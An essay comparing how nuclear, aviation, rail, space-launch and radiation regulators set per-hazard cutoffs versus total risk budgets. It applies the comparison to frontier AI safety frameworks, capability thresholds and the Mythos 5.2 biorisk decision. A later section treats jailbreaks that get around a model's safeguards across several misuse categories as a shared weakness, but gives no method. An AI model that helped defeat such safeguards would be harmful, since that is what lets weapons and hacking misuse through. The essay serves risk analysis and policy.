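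Saunders and Burns worked for an engineering consultancy that had developed one of the methods they tested, a treatment of electrical cabinets that the NRC had declined to endorse. Some of their changes were also extreme, such as removing every scenario in which smoke or heat drives the operators out of the control room. Their lowest estimates therefore show how much the assumptions matter, but they don't establish the true risk. Not every assumption in the old guidance was pessimistic, either. The guidance had halved the estimated chance of certain electrical faults in circuits with a particular kind of transformer, and later tests did not support the reduction.

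Pessimistic estimates inflate a screened total more than most figures, because analysts usually stop refining an estimate once it is below the cutoff. Suppose 40 fire compartments have rough estimates of 3 in 100 million per year each, for a total of 1.2 in a million. The rough estimate for the cabinet fire described by Jung and colleagues was eight times too high. If all 40 estimates are too high by the same factor, the true total is 1.5 in 10 million. A plant could then appear to exceed its cap on the screened total while actually being well below the cap.

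The share of the risk that analysts screened out depends on how pessimistic the rest of the assessment is as well. Suppose that the screened-out scenarios make up 1 in a million of a reported total of 10 in a million, or 10 per cent. If their estimates are eight times too high and the others are twice too high, the true share is

(1 / 8) / (1 / 8 + 9 / 2) ≈ 2.7 per cent.

If the estimates for the screened-out hazards are twice the true values and those for the remaining hazards are eight times the true values, the screened-out hazards' true share of the risk is about 31 per cent. It is more common for the screened-out estimates to be the more overstated ones, because analysts study the larger risks in more detail. The reverse can occur when a plant has a few very pessimistic fire estimates, as the Brazilian reactor did.

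At one plant in the American study, pessimistic assumptions hid an important risk. A fire in temporarily stored material contributed about 5 per cent of the plant's fire risk under the original assumptions and about 40 per cent after all the changes. Its share rose because the other risks had been overstated. If the total fell tenfold, the risk from that fire hardly changed. An inflated total also lets larger risks fall below any cutoff set as a share of the plant's risk.

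Pessimistic estimates also don't protect against a hazard that nobody estimated. Even if Rasmussen's team had used the most cautious methods available for every pipe and pump, fire would still have added nothing to their draft total.

### Missing causes that people overlook

*Fault Trees* (1978), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested whether people notice when an assessment leaves out something important. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The tree in this study covered reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

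Other participants received a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the amount that people with the full tree had given to the missing branches. Students with the full tree had put 7.8 per cent under "all other problems", and car mechanics 6.0 per cent.

| Participants | Branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share |
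|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems" in one case and 28 per cent in the other. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The mechanics did better but still moved only about 41 per cent, although they presumably knew about ignition systems.

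The result does not transfer directly to a reactor's core damage frequency. Participants had to divide 100 per cent among the branches, so a missing cause made the others look larger. In a PRA the frequencies do not have to add up to a fixed amount, so leaving out a hazard lowers the total. The experiment is more relevant to a reviewer judging whether a list of hazards is complete, or an expert adding an allowance for whatever it omits, as both are likely to underestimate what is missing.

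### Divided causes that seem more likely

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that different descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

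P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A is a general description and A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together cover it, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the cases reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them more vivid. This also explains the car experiment. People give more weight to an ignition fault when it has its own branch than when it is grouped under "all other problems".

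Tversky and Koehler asked students at Stanford University about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73 per cent. Dividing unnatural causes raised their total from 32 to 53 per cent. With a finer division, the answers for natural causes alone added up to 127 per cent, though the true total cannot exceed 100.

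Splitting a hazard into parts can lead experts to judge its total risk to be higher, but it also makes the hazard easier to drop if analysts apply a cutoff to each part. Suppose an expert puts the core damage frequency from flooding at 2 in a million per year. Asked separately about river floods, storm surges, heavy rain and dam failures, the expert gives 0.625 in a million for each. The total rises by a quarter, to 2.5 in a million. But if the cutoff is 1 in a million for each kind of flood, the analyst can drop all four, and the flood risk in the assessment falls from 2 in a million to zero.

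With only two kinds of flood, at 1.25 in a million each, both would stay in the assessment and the total would remain 2.5 in a million. Whether dividing a hazard raises or lowers the final figure depends on how many parts there are. If R is the judged risk of the whole, u is the factor by which dividing it raises the total, and c is the cutoff, then n equal parts all fall below the cutoff when

n > u × R / c.

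If an analyst keeps dividing a risk, every part can stay above the cutoff only if the total of their estimated probabilities grows as fast as the number of parts. In the study of deaths, dividing natural causes into three raised the total estimate by only 26 per cent, from 58 per cent to about 73, so the parts averaged about 24 per cent each. A sufficiently fine division will therefore usually remove the risk from the analysis, even though people tend to overestimate the parts.

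The car experiment suggests that a reviewer will hardly notice that the dropped parts are missing. If the same expert looked at an assessment that left out all floods and added an allowance for "other hazards", the allowance would probably be too small. This effect works in the opposite direction to the overestimate, but the overestimate occurs at an earlier stage and disappears from the record when the analyst drops the parts.

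The wording of a question has little effect on an estimate based on thousands of recorded pump failures, but an estimate for an event nobody has seen may depend almost entirely on expert judgement. In that case, an analyst could ask for the risk of the whole hazard as well as its parts and record both totals before applying a cutoff. In the flood example, the two totals would be 2 and 2.5 in a million, and either is a much better estimate than zero.

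## Limits on total risk in aviation, rail, space launch and radiation protection

A regulator that sets a cutoff for each hazard learns the total risk only if someone adds up the individual risks afterwards. It can instead set the largest total it will tolerate, often called a risk budget, and divide that among the hazards. If the budget is T and the designers expect N hazards, each is allowed T / N. The total then stays within T as long as no hazard exceeds its share and there are no more than N of them.

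The regulator can also add up the estimated risks and compare the sum with T, without assigning shares, as under the nuclear caps for screened-out fire compartments. Engineers then have to estimate the risk of every hazard, but nobody has to guess N in advance. Fixed shares are easier to use because each team can check its own part of a design without waiting for the others, but a wrong guess at N makes the budget meaningless.

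### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Designers of large airliners try to keep the probability of any failure that would destroy the aircraft to about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The history of that figure is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration advises manufacturers on showing that an aircraft's systems are safe. It begins with the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards from the design of aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. The limit for these accidents was therefore

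0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001 per flight hour,

or 1 in 10 million. The limit applied to all "catastrophic failure conditions" together. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever faults bring it about. Catastrophic ones kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft.

To check the sum, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard, which the British authority recognised as an "onerous and somewhat impractical task". It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the budget:

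0.0000001 / 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives the same derivation in its guidance accompanying *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the rules that follow it. The guidance says that nobody can tell whether a design meets the total until all the systems have been analysed together, and that regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". Because analysing the total was too much work, regulators replaced the limit on it with a limit on each item.

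### An aircraft with 300 failure conditions

Suppose an airliner has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of exactly 1 in a billion per flight hour. Each condition passes, but the total is 3 in 10 million, three times the original budget. To stay within the budget, the designers would have to get each condition down to about 1 in 3 billion. Without that reduction, a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have an expected 0.9 accidents a year from system failures, instead of the 0.3 allowed by the budget.

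The total could be higher still, because the FAA asks only for a probability "on the order of" 1 in a billion and may accept a calculated value up to three times that. With 300 conditions at 3 in a billion each, the total would be 9 in 10 million per flight hour, nearly the rate the British authority started from for severe accidents of every kind.

Equal shares can also be too strict. If 99 conditions have a probability of 1 in 100 billion each and the last has 5 in a billion, the total is about 6 in a billion, or 6 per cent of the budget. The last condition still fails, even with the FAA's allowance. A designer with a single budget for the whole aircraft could accept that condition and spend the effort elsewhere.

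The FAA's stated objectives for catastrophic failures apply to each failure condition separately and do not limit the total risk. The assumed count of 100 such conditions has not changed since Concorde, although the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes modern aircraft systems as much more integrated than they were in 1970, when the agency set its earlier safety criteria. Integration might add failure conditions or merge several into one, so it is a good reason to recount them but does not prove that 100 is now too low.

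The FAA defends the old values on the grounds that safety in service remains acceptable, and warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. The service record is reassuring about the method as a whole, which has other requirements besides the 1 in a billion limit. For example, it forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The record can't show how much of the safety comes from the limit, or whether that safety would last if the number of failure conditions tripled.

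### What prevents finer division in aviation

A manufacturer cannot easily pass the aviation test by splitting a failure condition according to its causes, because the FAA expects the calculation for each condition to include every combination of failures and events that contributes to it. If each of five combinations has a 0.8 in a billion probability of disabling the pitch controls, the condition has a total probability of about 4 in a billion and fails the test.

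The FAA also tells manufacturers not to average a brief danger over a long flight. If a failure matters only during landing, they are to divide its probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. A probability of 5 in a billion per flight therefore counts as 5 in a billion per hour. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, it would be 0.5 in a billion per hour and would meet the limit.

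European (EASA) rules do directly limit one sum, the total probability of certain latent failures, which are failures that neither the crew nor the mechanics know about. A latent failure may do no harm until a second failure occurs. Where a latent failure and an evident one would together be catastrophic, all the latent failures that could combine with that evident failure must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Four latent failures at 4 in 10,000 each would therefore exceed the limit together, although any one of them would be well within it.

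The original budget covers only catastrophic conditions, and its derivation sets no total for "hazardous" conditions, which may kill a small number of people. Each hazardous condition has its own limit of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour, the same as the limit for all catastrophic conditions combined.

The figure of 1 in a billion has also spread to aircraft that the original estimate did not cover. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a plan by EASA to apply it to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only 20 catastrophic failure conditions, the limit would allow a total of 2 in 100 million per flight hour, one-fifth of the airliner budget. With 300 conditions, the allowed total would be three times that budget.

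### A proportion that nobody has to define

European railways have a rule that looks much closer to a cap on the total risk from screened-out hazards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when a company makes a significant change to the railway, such as installing a new signalling system. The company must list all reasonably foreseeable hazards, but need not further analyse those whose risk is "broadly acceptable". A risk may count as broadly acceptable when it is so small that no additional safety measure would be reasonable. The experts who classify the hazards must also take into account that the broadly acceptable risks together do not exceed "a defined proportion of the overall risk".

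The limit on the total risk prevents a company from screening out most of the risk in small pieces. That limit alone would still let the company screen out a small risk that a cheap measure would reduce, so the test for each hazard keeps such risks in the analysis.

The weakness is that the regulation doesn't give a figure for the proportion or specify who should set one. It makes the company responsible for the risk assessment, so the company will presumably choose the figure unless another rule sets it. Suppose a signalling project has 50 minor hazards, each with 0.2 per cent of the overall risk, or 10 per cent in total. The company could comply with the regulation by setting the proportion at 15 per cent and leaving all 50 without further analysis, or by setting it at 5 per cent and leaving only 25.

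It may also be impossible to calculate the proportion. The regulation lets a company show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice or by comparing the new system with one already proven in use, and neither method requires a number. Even an explicit risk estimate may be qualitative. If most of the risks on the list have not been quantified, there is no total from which to calculate 5 or 15 per cent.

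An independent assessment body checks the work. The company must record every hazard, including those it does not analyse, and justify each classification so that the assessors can review it. The assessors could therefore ask what proportion the company used and how it added up the risks. But the company normally appoints them, and they may be part of the same organisation if they are independent enough to qualify. The company also decides what to do about their conclusions, although it must justify and document any disagreement. The national safety authority may ask for further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, which would be difficult if nobody has added up the risks.

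The European Commission's regulation addresses the accumulation of small changes over time. A change that is not significant does not go through the full process, and where no national rule exists, the company decides which changes are significant. It must consider all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it had judged not significant, though the regulation does not define "recent". Ten minor alterations to a set of railway points could make the eleventh significant, even if it was no larger than the others.

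Railways also have a numerical target for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce its risk further once the frequency is at or below 1 in a billion per operating hour, provided it also meets requirements on design quality and safe installation. The number is the same as in aviation, but the regulation does not derive it from a limit on total risk or an assumed number of failures. The regulation also forbids using the target as an overall limit for a country's railway.

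### Three limits become one for rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial space launches and measures the danger to the public in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would harm. Until 2016, it allowed an expendable rocket up to 30 in a million expected casualties each from falling debris, toxic gases, and the blast wave of a distant explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined.

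According to the FAA's account in the Federal Register (2014), it adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 in a million for debris in 1999, and in 2000 it proposed the same limit for debris, gas and blast combined. Commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA thought that a total for all hazards would be "an ideal approach", but it had no historical data to justify a higher combined limit. It also saw technical difficulties, because the three hazards injure people in different ways and analysts used different pessimistic assumptions for each. In 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million, so the total risk allowed was three times what it had proposed in 2000.

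By 2016 the agency had several reasons to change course:

- The Air Force and NASA had both adopted a combined limit of 100 in a million in 2010, the Air Force after more than 5,000 launches under the older limit.
- The law allows the FAA to regulate commercial launches only as far as necessary to protect the public, and it saw no data to justify being stricter than the other two agencies.
- Companies needed waivers for missions that the FAA considered safe. SpaceX got one in 2010 for a flight with 47 in a million expected casualties from debris over launch and reentry. The FAA estimated that needing fewer waivers would save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

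The Air Force's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of 5,000 launches had been at the new limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties, the expected total would be 0.5. If casualties occurred singly and independently, the chance of none would be about 61 per cent. Even at twice the limit, a record without casualties would not be very surprising. The FAA denied relying on a small number of successful launches, and cited the judgement of the Air Force and NASA. It also refused a request from the rocket company Blue Origin for a limit of 1 in 1,000, because too few launches above 1 in 10,000 had taken place to justify it.

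### Whether the new launch limit was stricter

For expendable rockets, the combined limit was looser than the three separate limits it replaced. Any launch that met the old limits had a total of at most 90 in a million expected casualties, so it also met the new one. A single hazard could now account for all the permitted risk, so debris alone could reach more than three times its old limit.

Rounding loosened the rule further. The FAA expressed the limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and the launch passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this made the effective limit 50 per cent higher than the one the Air Force and NASA used in practice. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For example, for a new rocket with two successful flights and no failures, the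 FAA's method gives a failure probability of 28 per cent, with about a 20 per cent chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

The FAA is right that the estimates are uncertain, but uncertainty does not explain why the doubtful cases should pass. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have made the effective maximum 95 in a million. The FAA rejected this because it would imply more precision than the estimates have, although 9 in 100,000 also has only one significant figure.

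Reusable rockets and spacecraft returning to Earth previously had a single debris risk limit of 30 in a million for launch and reentry together. The FAA had refused to separate the two phases because the total could then reach 60 in a million. In 2016 it gave each phase its own limit of 100 in a million, reasoning that a spacecraft passes a health check in orbit before anyone decides to bring it back. Suborbital flights, which come down without a separate decision to return, kept a single limit for the whole trip.

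But the new limits also covered toxic gases, which the old limit for these vehicles had not. A spacecraft with 20 in a million expected casualties from debris and 150 in a million from leaking propellant could have passed before but would now fail. Both budgets still left out the risk that a spacecraft fails its health check and later falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA does not count this risk because the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

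The limits described here are those of the 2016 rule, and the FAA (2020) issued a further launch rule four years later.

### Radiation doses too small to regulate

Radiation protection uses a dose budget to decide which practices, such as using household smoke detectors that contain a little radioactive material, need no regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats a few tens of microsieverts a year as a trivial dose for an individual. An average person receives roughly 2,400 microsieverts a year from natural sources. Because one person may be exposed to several exempt practices, the agency allows each only part of the trivial dose, about 10 microsieverts a year.

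If a total of up to 30 microsieverts a year is trivial, a person can be exposed to three exempt practices that each give the full 10 microsieverts. Someone exposed to ten would receive 100. But the number of exempt practices in a country can grow without anyone receiving that much, because different practices usually affect different people most. A person's total depends mainly on how many practices expose them heavily. On an aircraft, by contrast, everyone on board is exposed to all of its failure conditions.

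Like other limits on individual risk, this one does not limit the total number of deaths in a large population. If the chance of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, as is commonly assumed, a dose of 10 microsieverts carries a risk of 5 in 10 million. If 10 million people each received that dose in a year, the expected number of deaths from that year's exposure would be five.

### Where each budget starts again

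| Field | What the rule adds up | Who counts the items | What happens when the count grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Causes of each failure condition, but not the conditions themselves | Nobody; regulators assumed 100 conditions | The total can exceed the original budget |
| Rail | All broadly acceptable risks in one change | The company, with a check by independent assessors | Less room for each risk, if the company has set a proportion |
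| Space launch | Expected casualties from three hazards in one launch or reentry | The FAA names the hazards and the operator estimates them | The total for a launch stays capped, but more launches add more risk |
| Radiation | All of a person's exposure to one exempt practice | Nobody; the limit allows for several practices | A person exposed to many practices can exceed the trivial dose |

Of the four limits, the launch limit is the hardest to avoid by dividing hazards. Splitting debris into 50 sizes would not help an operator meet it. The rail rule would work equally well if it set a numerical limit.

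A risk limit for each launch, like a cap for each reactor, lets the total risk grow with the number of launches. An operator with 200 launches a year, each at 1 in 10,000, would create 0.02 expected casualties a year without breaking the limit, and one with 1,000 launches would create 0.1. The FAA said it would review the limit periodically, considering factors such as the number of launches, but the rule sets no annual limit. To hold the annual figure at 0.02 with 1,000 launches, the agency would have to lower the limit for each launch to 2 in 100,000, and one company's limit would then depend on how often its competitors flew.

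A risk budget for each unit of activity makes more sense when the people at risk also get the benefit. A passenger who flies twice as many hours takes twice the risk but also travels twice as far, whereas someone who lives near a launch site gets no such benefit from additional launches. The FAA limits the risk to any one member of the public, but for expendable rockets the 2016 rule kept a separate limit of 1 in a million for each of the three hazards. A neighbour could therefore face a risk of up to 3 in a million from one launch, or 3 in 10,000 a year from a hundred launches.

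## AI misuse assessed one category at a time

Companies that build advanced AI models must also choose between separate limits and a limit on total risk, and so far they have relied on separate limits. Before releasing a model, a developer compares its test results in each category with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to adding safeguards. These may include filters that block certain requests or tighter security around the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and describes capability thresholds as a shared feature.

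If a model reaches the threshold for one category, the developer adds safeguards for that category. But the policy may require no added safeguards for a model just below every threshold, regardless of the combined risk.

### How three companies divide severe risks

Anthropic says the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy is 3.4, in effect since July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published under this policy in August, is organised by threat model, a description of how a catastrophe could come about. Two of the four threat models concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with making known kinds of weapon, and the higher, CB-2, covers help with making new kinds. The other two threat models concern misaligned AI and the automation of AI research. Cyberattacks are not one of the four, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and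 reports the results separately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

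Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting this framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards, so crossing a threshold changes the conditions for release but does not necessarily prevent it.

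Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses capability thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". For misuse, they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some of these areas. The company also says it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

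The three companies divide the same broad danger into different categories. Google DeepMind groups nuclear weapons with biological ones and has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI tracks neither nuclear weapons nor manipulation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks among OpenAI's "Research Categories", areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

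Leaving out a category in this way resembles the qualitative screening of rooms in a nuclear plant. OpenAI may have good reasons for it, since a language model cannot supply enriched uranium. But without an estimate for the category, nobody can add its risk to the risk from the other categories.

Dividing a category can also change the result of a test. Suppose a developer had separate thresholds for helping someone obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. A model might be below all three and still be very useful to someone who needed a little help with each step. That model would be more likely to exceed a single threshold for the whole task. But division can make a policy stricter, because each new threshold can trigger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two, with separate safeguards for each level.

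### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one new model under two names on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the CB-2 threshold. An independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon.

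Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people used the model on difficult research tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. At eight hours a day, those estimates are about 7.5 and 4.2 times the 16 hours.

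Other results showed the model's weaknesses. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. The question matters because the estimated time saving had nearly doubled in seven weeks. Low feasibility is a good reason to think the model cannot yet replace experts, and saving time on an unworkable plan may help an attacker little. But unless someone sets a threshold in advance, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of test will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

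Small improvements can also add up across releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If each model were 20 per cent more useful to an attacker than the last, five such steps would make the latest model about 2.5 times as useful as the first. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss this cumulative increase. The list of disqualifying weaknesses is a better reference, provided Anthropic keeps it fixed.

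The company adds some protections before a model reaches CB-2. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many decisions are made in this range below the threshold, and proposes official warning levels based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. These would reduce the risk from models just below a threshold, but developers would still judge biology separately from other risks.

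The November release also came close to another threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's own AI development that is attributable to AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. METR and Anthropic may not measure acceleration in the same way. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold either, but Mowshowitz disagrees. The company assessed the model against each threshold separately, without asking whether being close to both was acceptable.

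### Whether any framework adds up the risks

None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on the combined risk from all categories or gives a procedure for adding up the risk that remains below each threshold.

Anthropic comes closest to assessing cumulative risk. Its policy has required Risk Reports since February 2026, which the company describes as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models". Combining risk across models is useful because an older model remains dangerous after a newer one appears. But the company reports the results for each threat model separately, and in words rather than numbers. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four ratings had risen since February, although neither was above "low". If "low" meant an annual probability of up to 1 per cent, four risks rated "low" could total up to 4 per cent.

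Anthropic's February report includes a section on "cross-cutting" matters, which discusses how AI could accelerate further progress and the benefits of having Anthropic among the leading developers. Both topics affect several threat models at once, but neither discussion estimates total risk.

Independent experts wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) for the European Commission. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also look for others.

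For each systemic risk, the Code requires the developer to define tiers, normally based on the model's capabilities, or some other test of what is acceptable. The developer must then apply these criteria with a safety margin and decide whether each risk, and "the overall systemic risk", is acceptable. It may go ahead only if the answer to both questions is yes.

It does not explain how to reach the second one. The developer must justify how its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable, but there is no limit on the total and no formula for combining the individual risks. A developer could argue that the overall risk must be acceptable because each individual risk is, but that inference fails for 150 small reactor scenarios. A better justification would include an estimate or upper bound for each risk, and their sum. The European railway rule has the same gap.

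OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It uses "systemic" for the risks that either law covers. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so OpenAI starts from thresholds it set for separate categories when it answers the European question about overall risk.

### Ten categories below 1 per cent

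An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer divides misuse into ten subcategories and estimates that each has a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The cutoff is 1 per cent for each, so all ten pass. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^10 ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 per cent. Over five years it is about 33 per cent, if nothing changes. To keep the annual total at 1 per cent, the developer would need a cutoff of about 0.1 per cent for each subcategory.

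Independence is doubtful here, because the same safeguards often protect against several kinds of misuse. A single "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, may work for both biology and hacking. Suppose the ten catastrophes are possible only in a year when someone finds a jailbreak that works for everything, and the chance of that is 5 per cent. In such a year, each catastrophe has an independent 16 per cent chance of happening. Each subcategory still has an annual risk of 0.8 per cent, but the combined risk changes.

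| Relation between the ten risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Average number of catastrophes in a year when any occur |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same year | 8.0% | 1 |
| Independent | 7.7% | 1.04 |
| All depend on one jailbreak | 4.1% | 1.9 |
| Always happen together | 0.8% | 10 |

The expected number of catastrophes is 0.08 per year in every row. A shared weakness makes a year without any catastrophe more likely, but it also raises the average number of catastrophes in the years that have them. A developer that reported only the chance of at least one catastrophe could make its safeguards look better by relying on the same filter for everything.

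Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating for known kinds of weapon. The gap did not show that anyone had misused the model, but the earlier rating had depended on filters that were not running for some of the traffic.

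### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The example assumes that developers have annual probabilities to compare with a cutoff. In practice their thresholds describe what a model can do. The likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how often they try, and whether safeguards or the police stop them.

Suppose 100 people a year try to use each of two models to make a biological weapon. The first model is above the capability threshold and gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts. The second is below the threshold, gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance, and has no added safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is

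100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year for the first model, and

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 per year for the second.

The model below the threshold is ten times as dangerous. Counting the thresholds crossed or adding up test scores would therefore be a poor measure of total risk. Some thresholds refer to harm as well as ability. Google DeepMind's level for manipulation, for example, requires abilities that could reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. But applying it still takes a judgement about how people would use the model.

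AI misuse categories also overlap more than well-defined accident scenarios do. An attacker might use a model to break into a laboratory's computers, steal the design of a pathogen, and then get its help growing the pathogen. The summed risk includes this attack twice if the cyber and biology teams both count it in full, and omits it if each team leaves it to the other. A model below both thresholds might also be good enough at hacking and biology for the combined plan to work. Ten categories have 45 pairs, and a developer that tests one ability at a time may never examine them.

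Nuclear analysts can add up very different accidents because they all end in core damage. AI misuse has no such single outcome. A biological attack may kill people, a cyberattack may mainly destroy wealth, and manipulation may undermine an election. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes both deaths and financial losses, but a threshold for "severe" does not establish how many dollars count as much as one death. A developer could avoid the problem by adding up only risks with the same outcome, such as events that kill more than 1,000 people. The FAA does something similar with its launch limit. Analysts would then need a separate total for economic damage and might have no total for harm to elections.

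The largest difference may be the shortage of evidence. Engineers have decades of records on pumps, valves and pipe breaks, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI misuse. AI models also change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, so an annual estimate made for the first would have been out of date long before the year ended. Nuclear engineers also have to assess events that nobody has observed, such as extreme solar flares, but the hazard from the Sun doesn't grow every few months as AI capabilities do.

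These differences make it hard to calculate a precise total, but they are no reason to think the total is small. Most of them also make it hard to defend a limit on a single category. For example, a biology team that cannot estimate the chance of an attack cannot show that it is below 1 per cent.

### Methods for estimating a total

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which are defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people ultimately want to limit, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release directly. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. If estimates improve, risk thresholds could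 play a more direct part. They also argue that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

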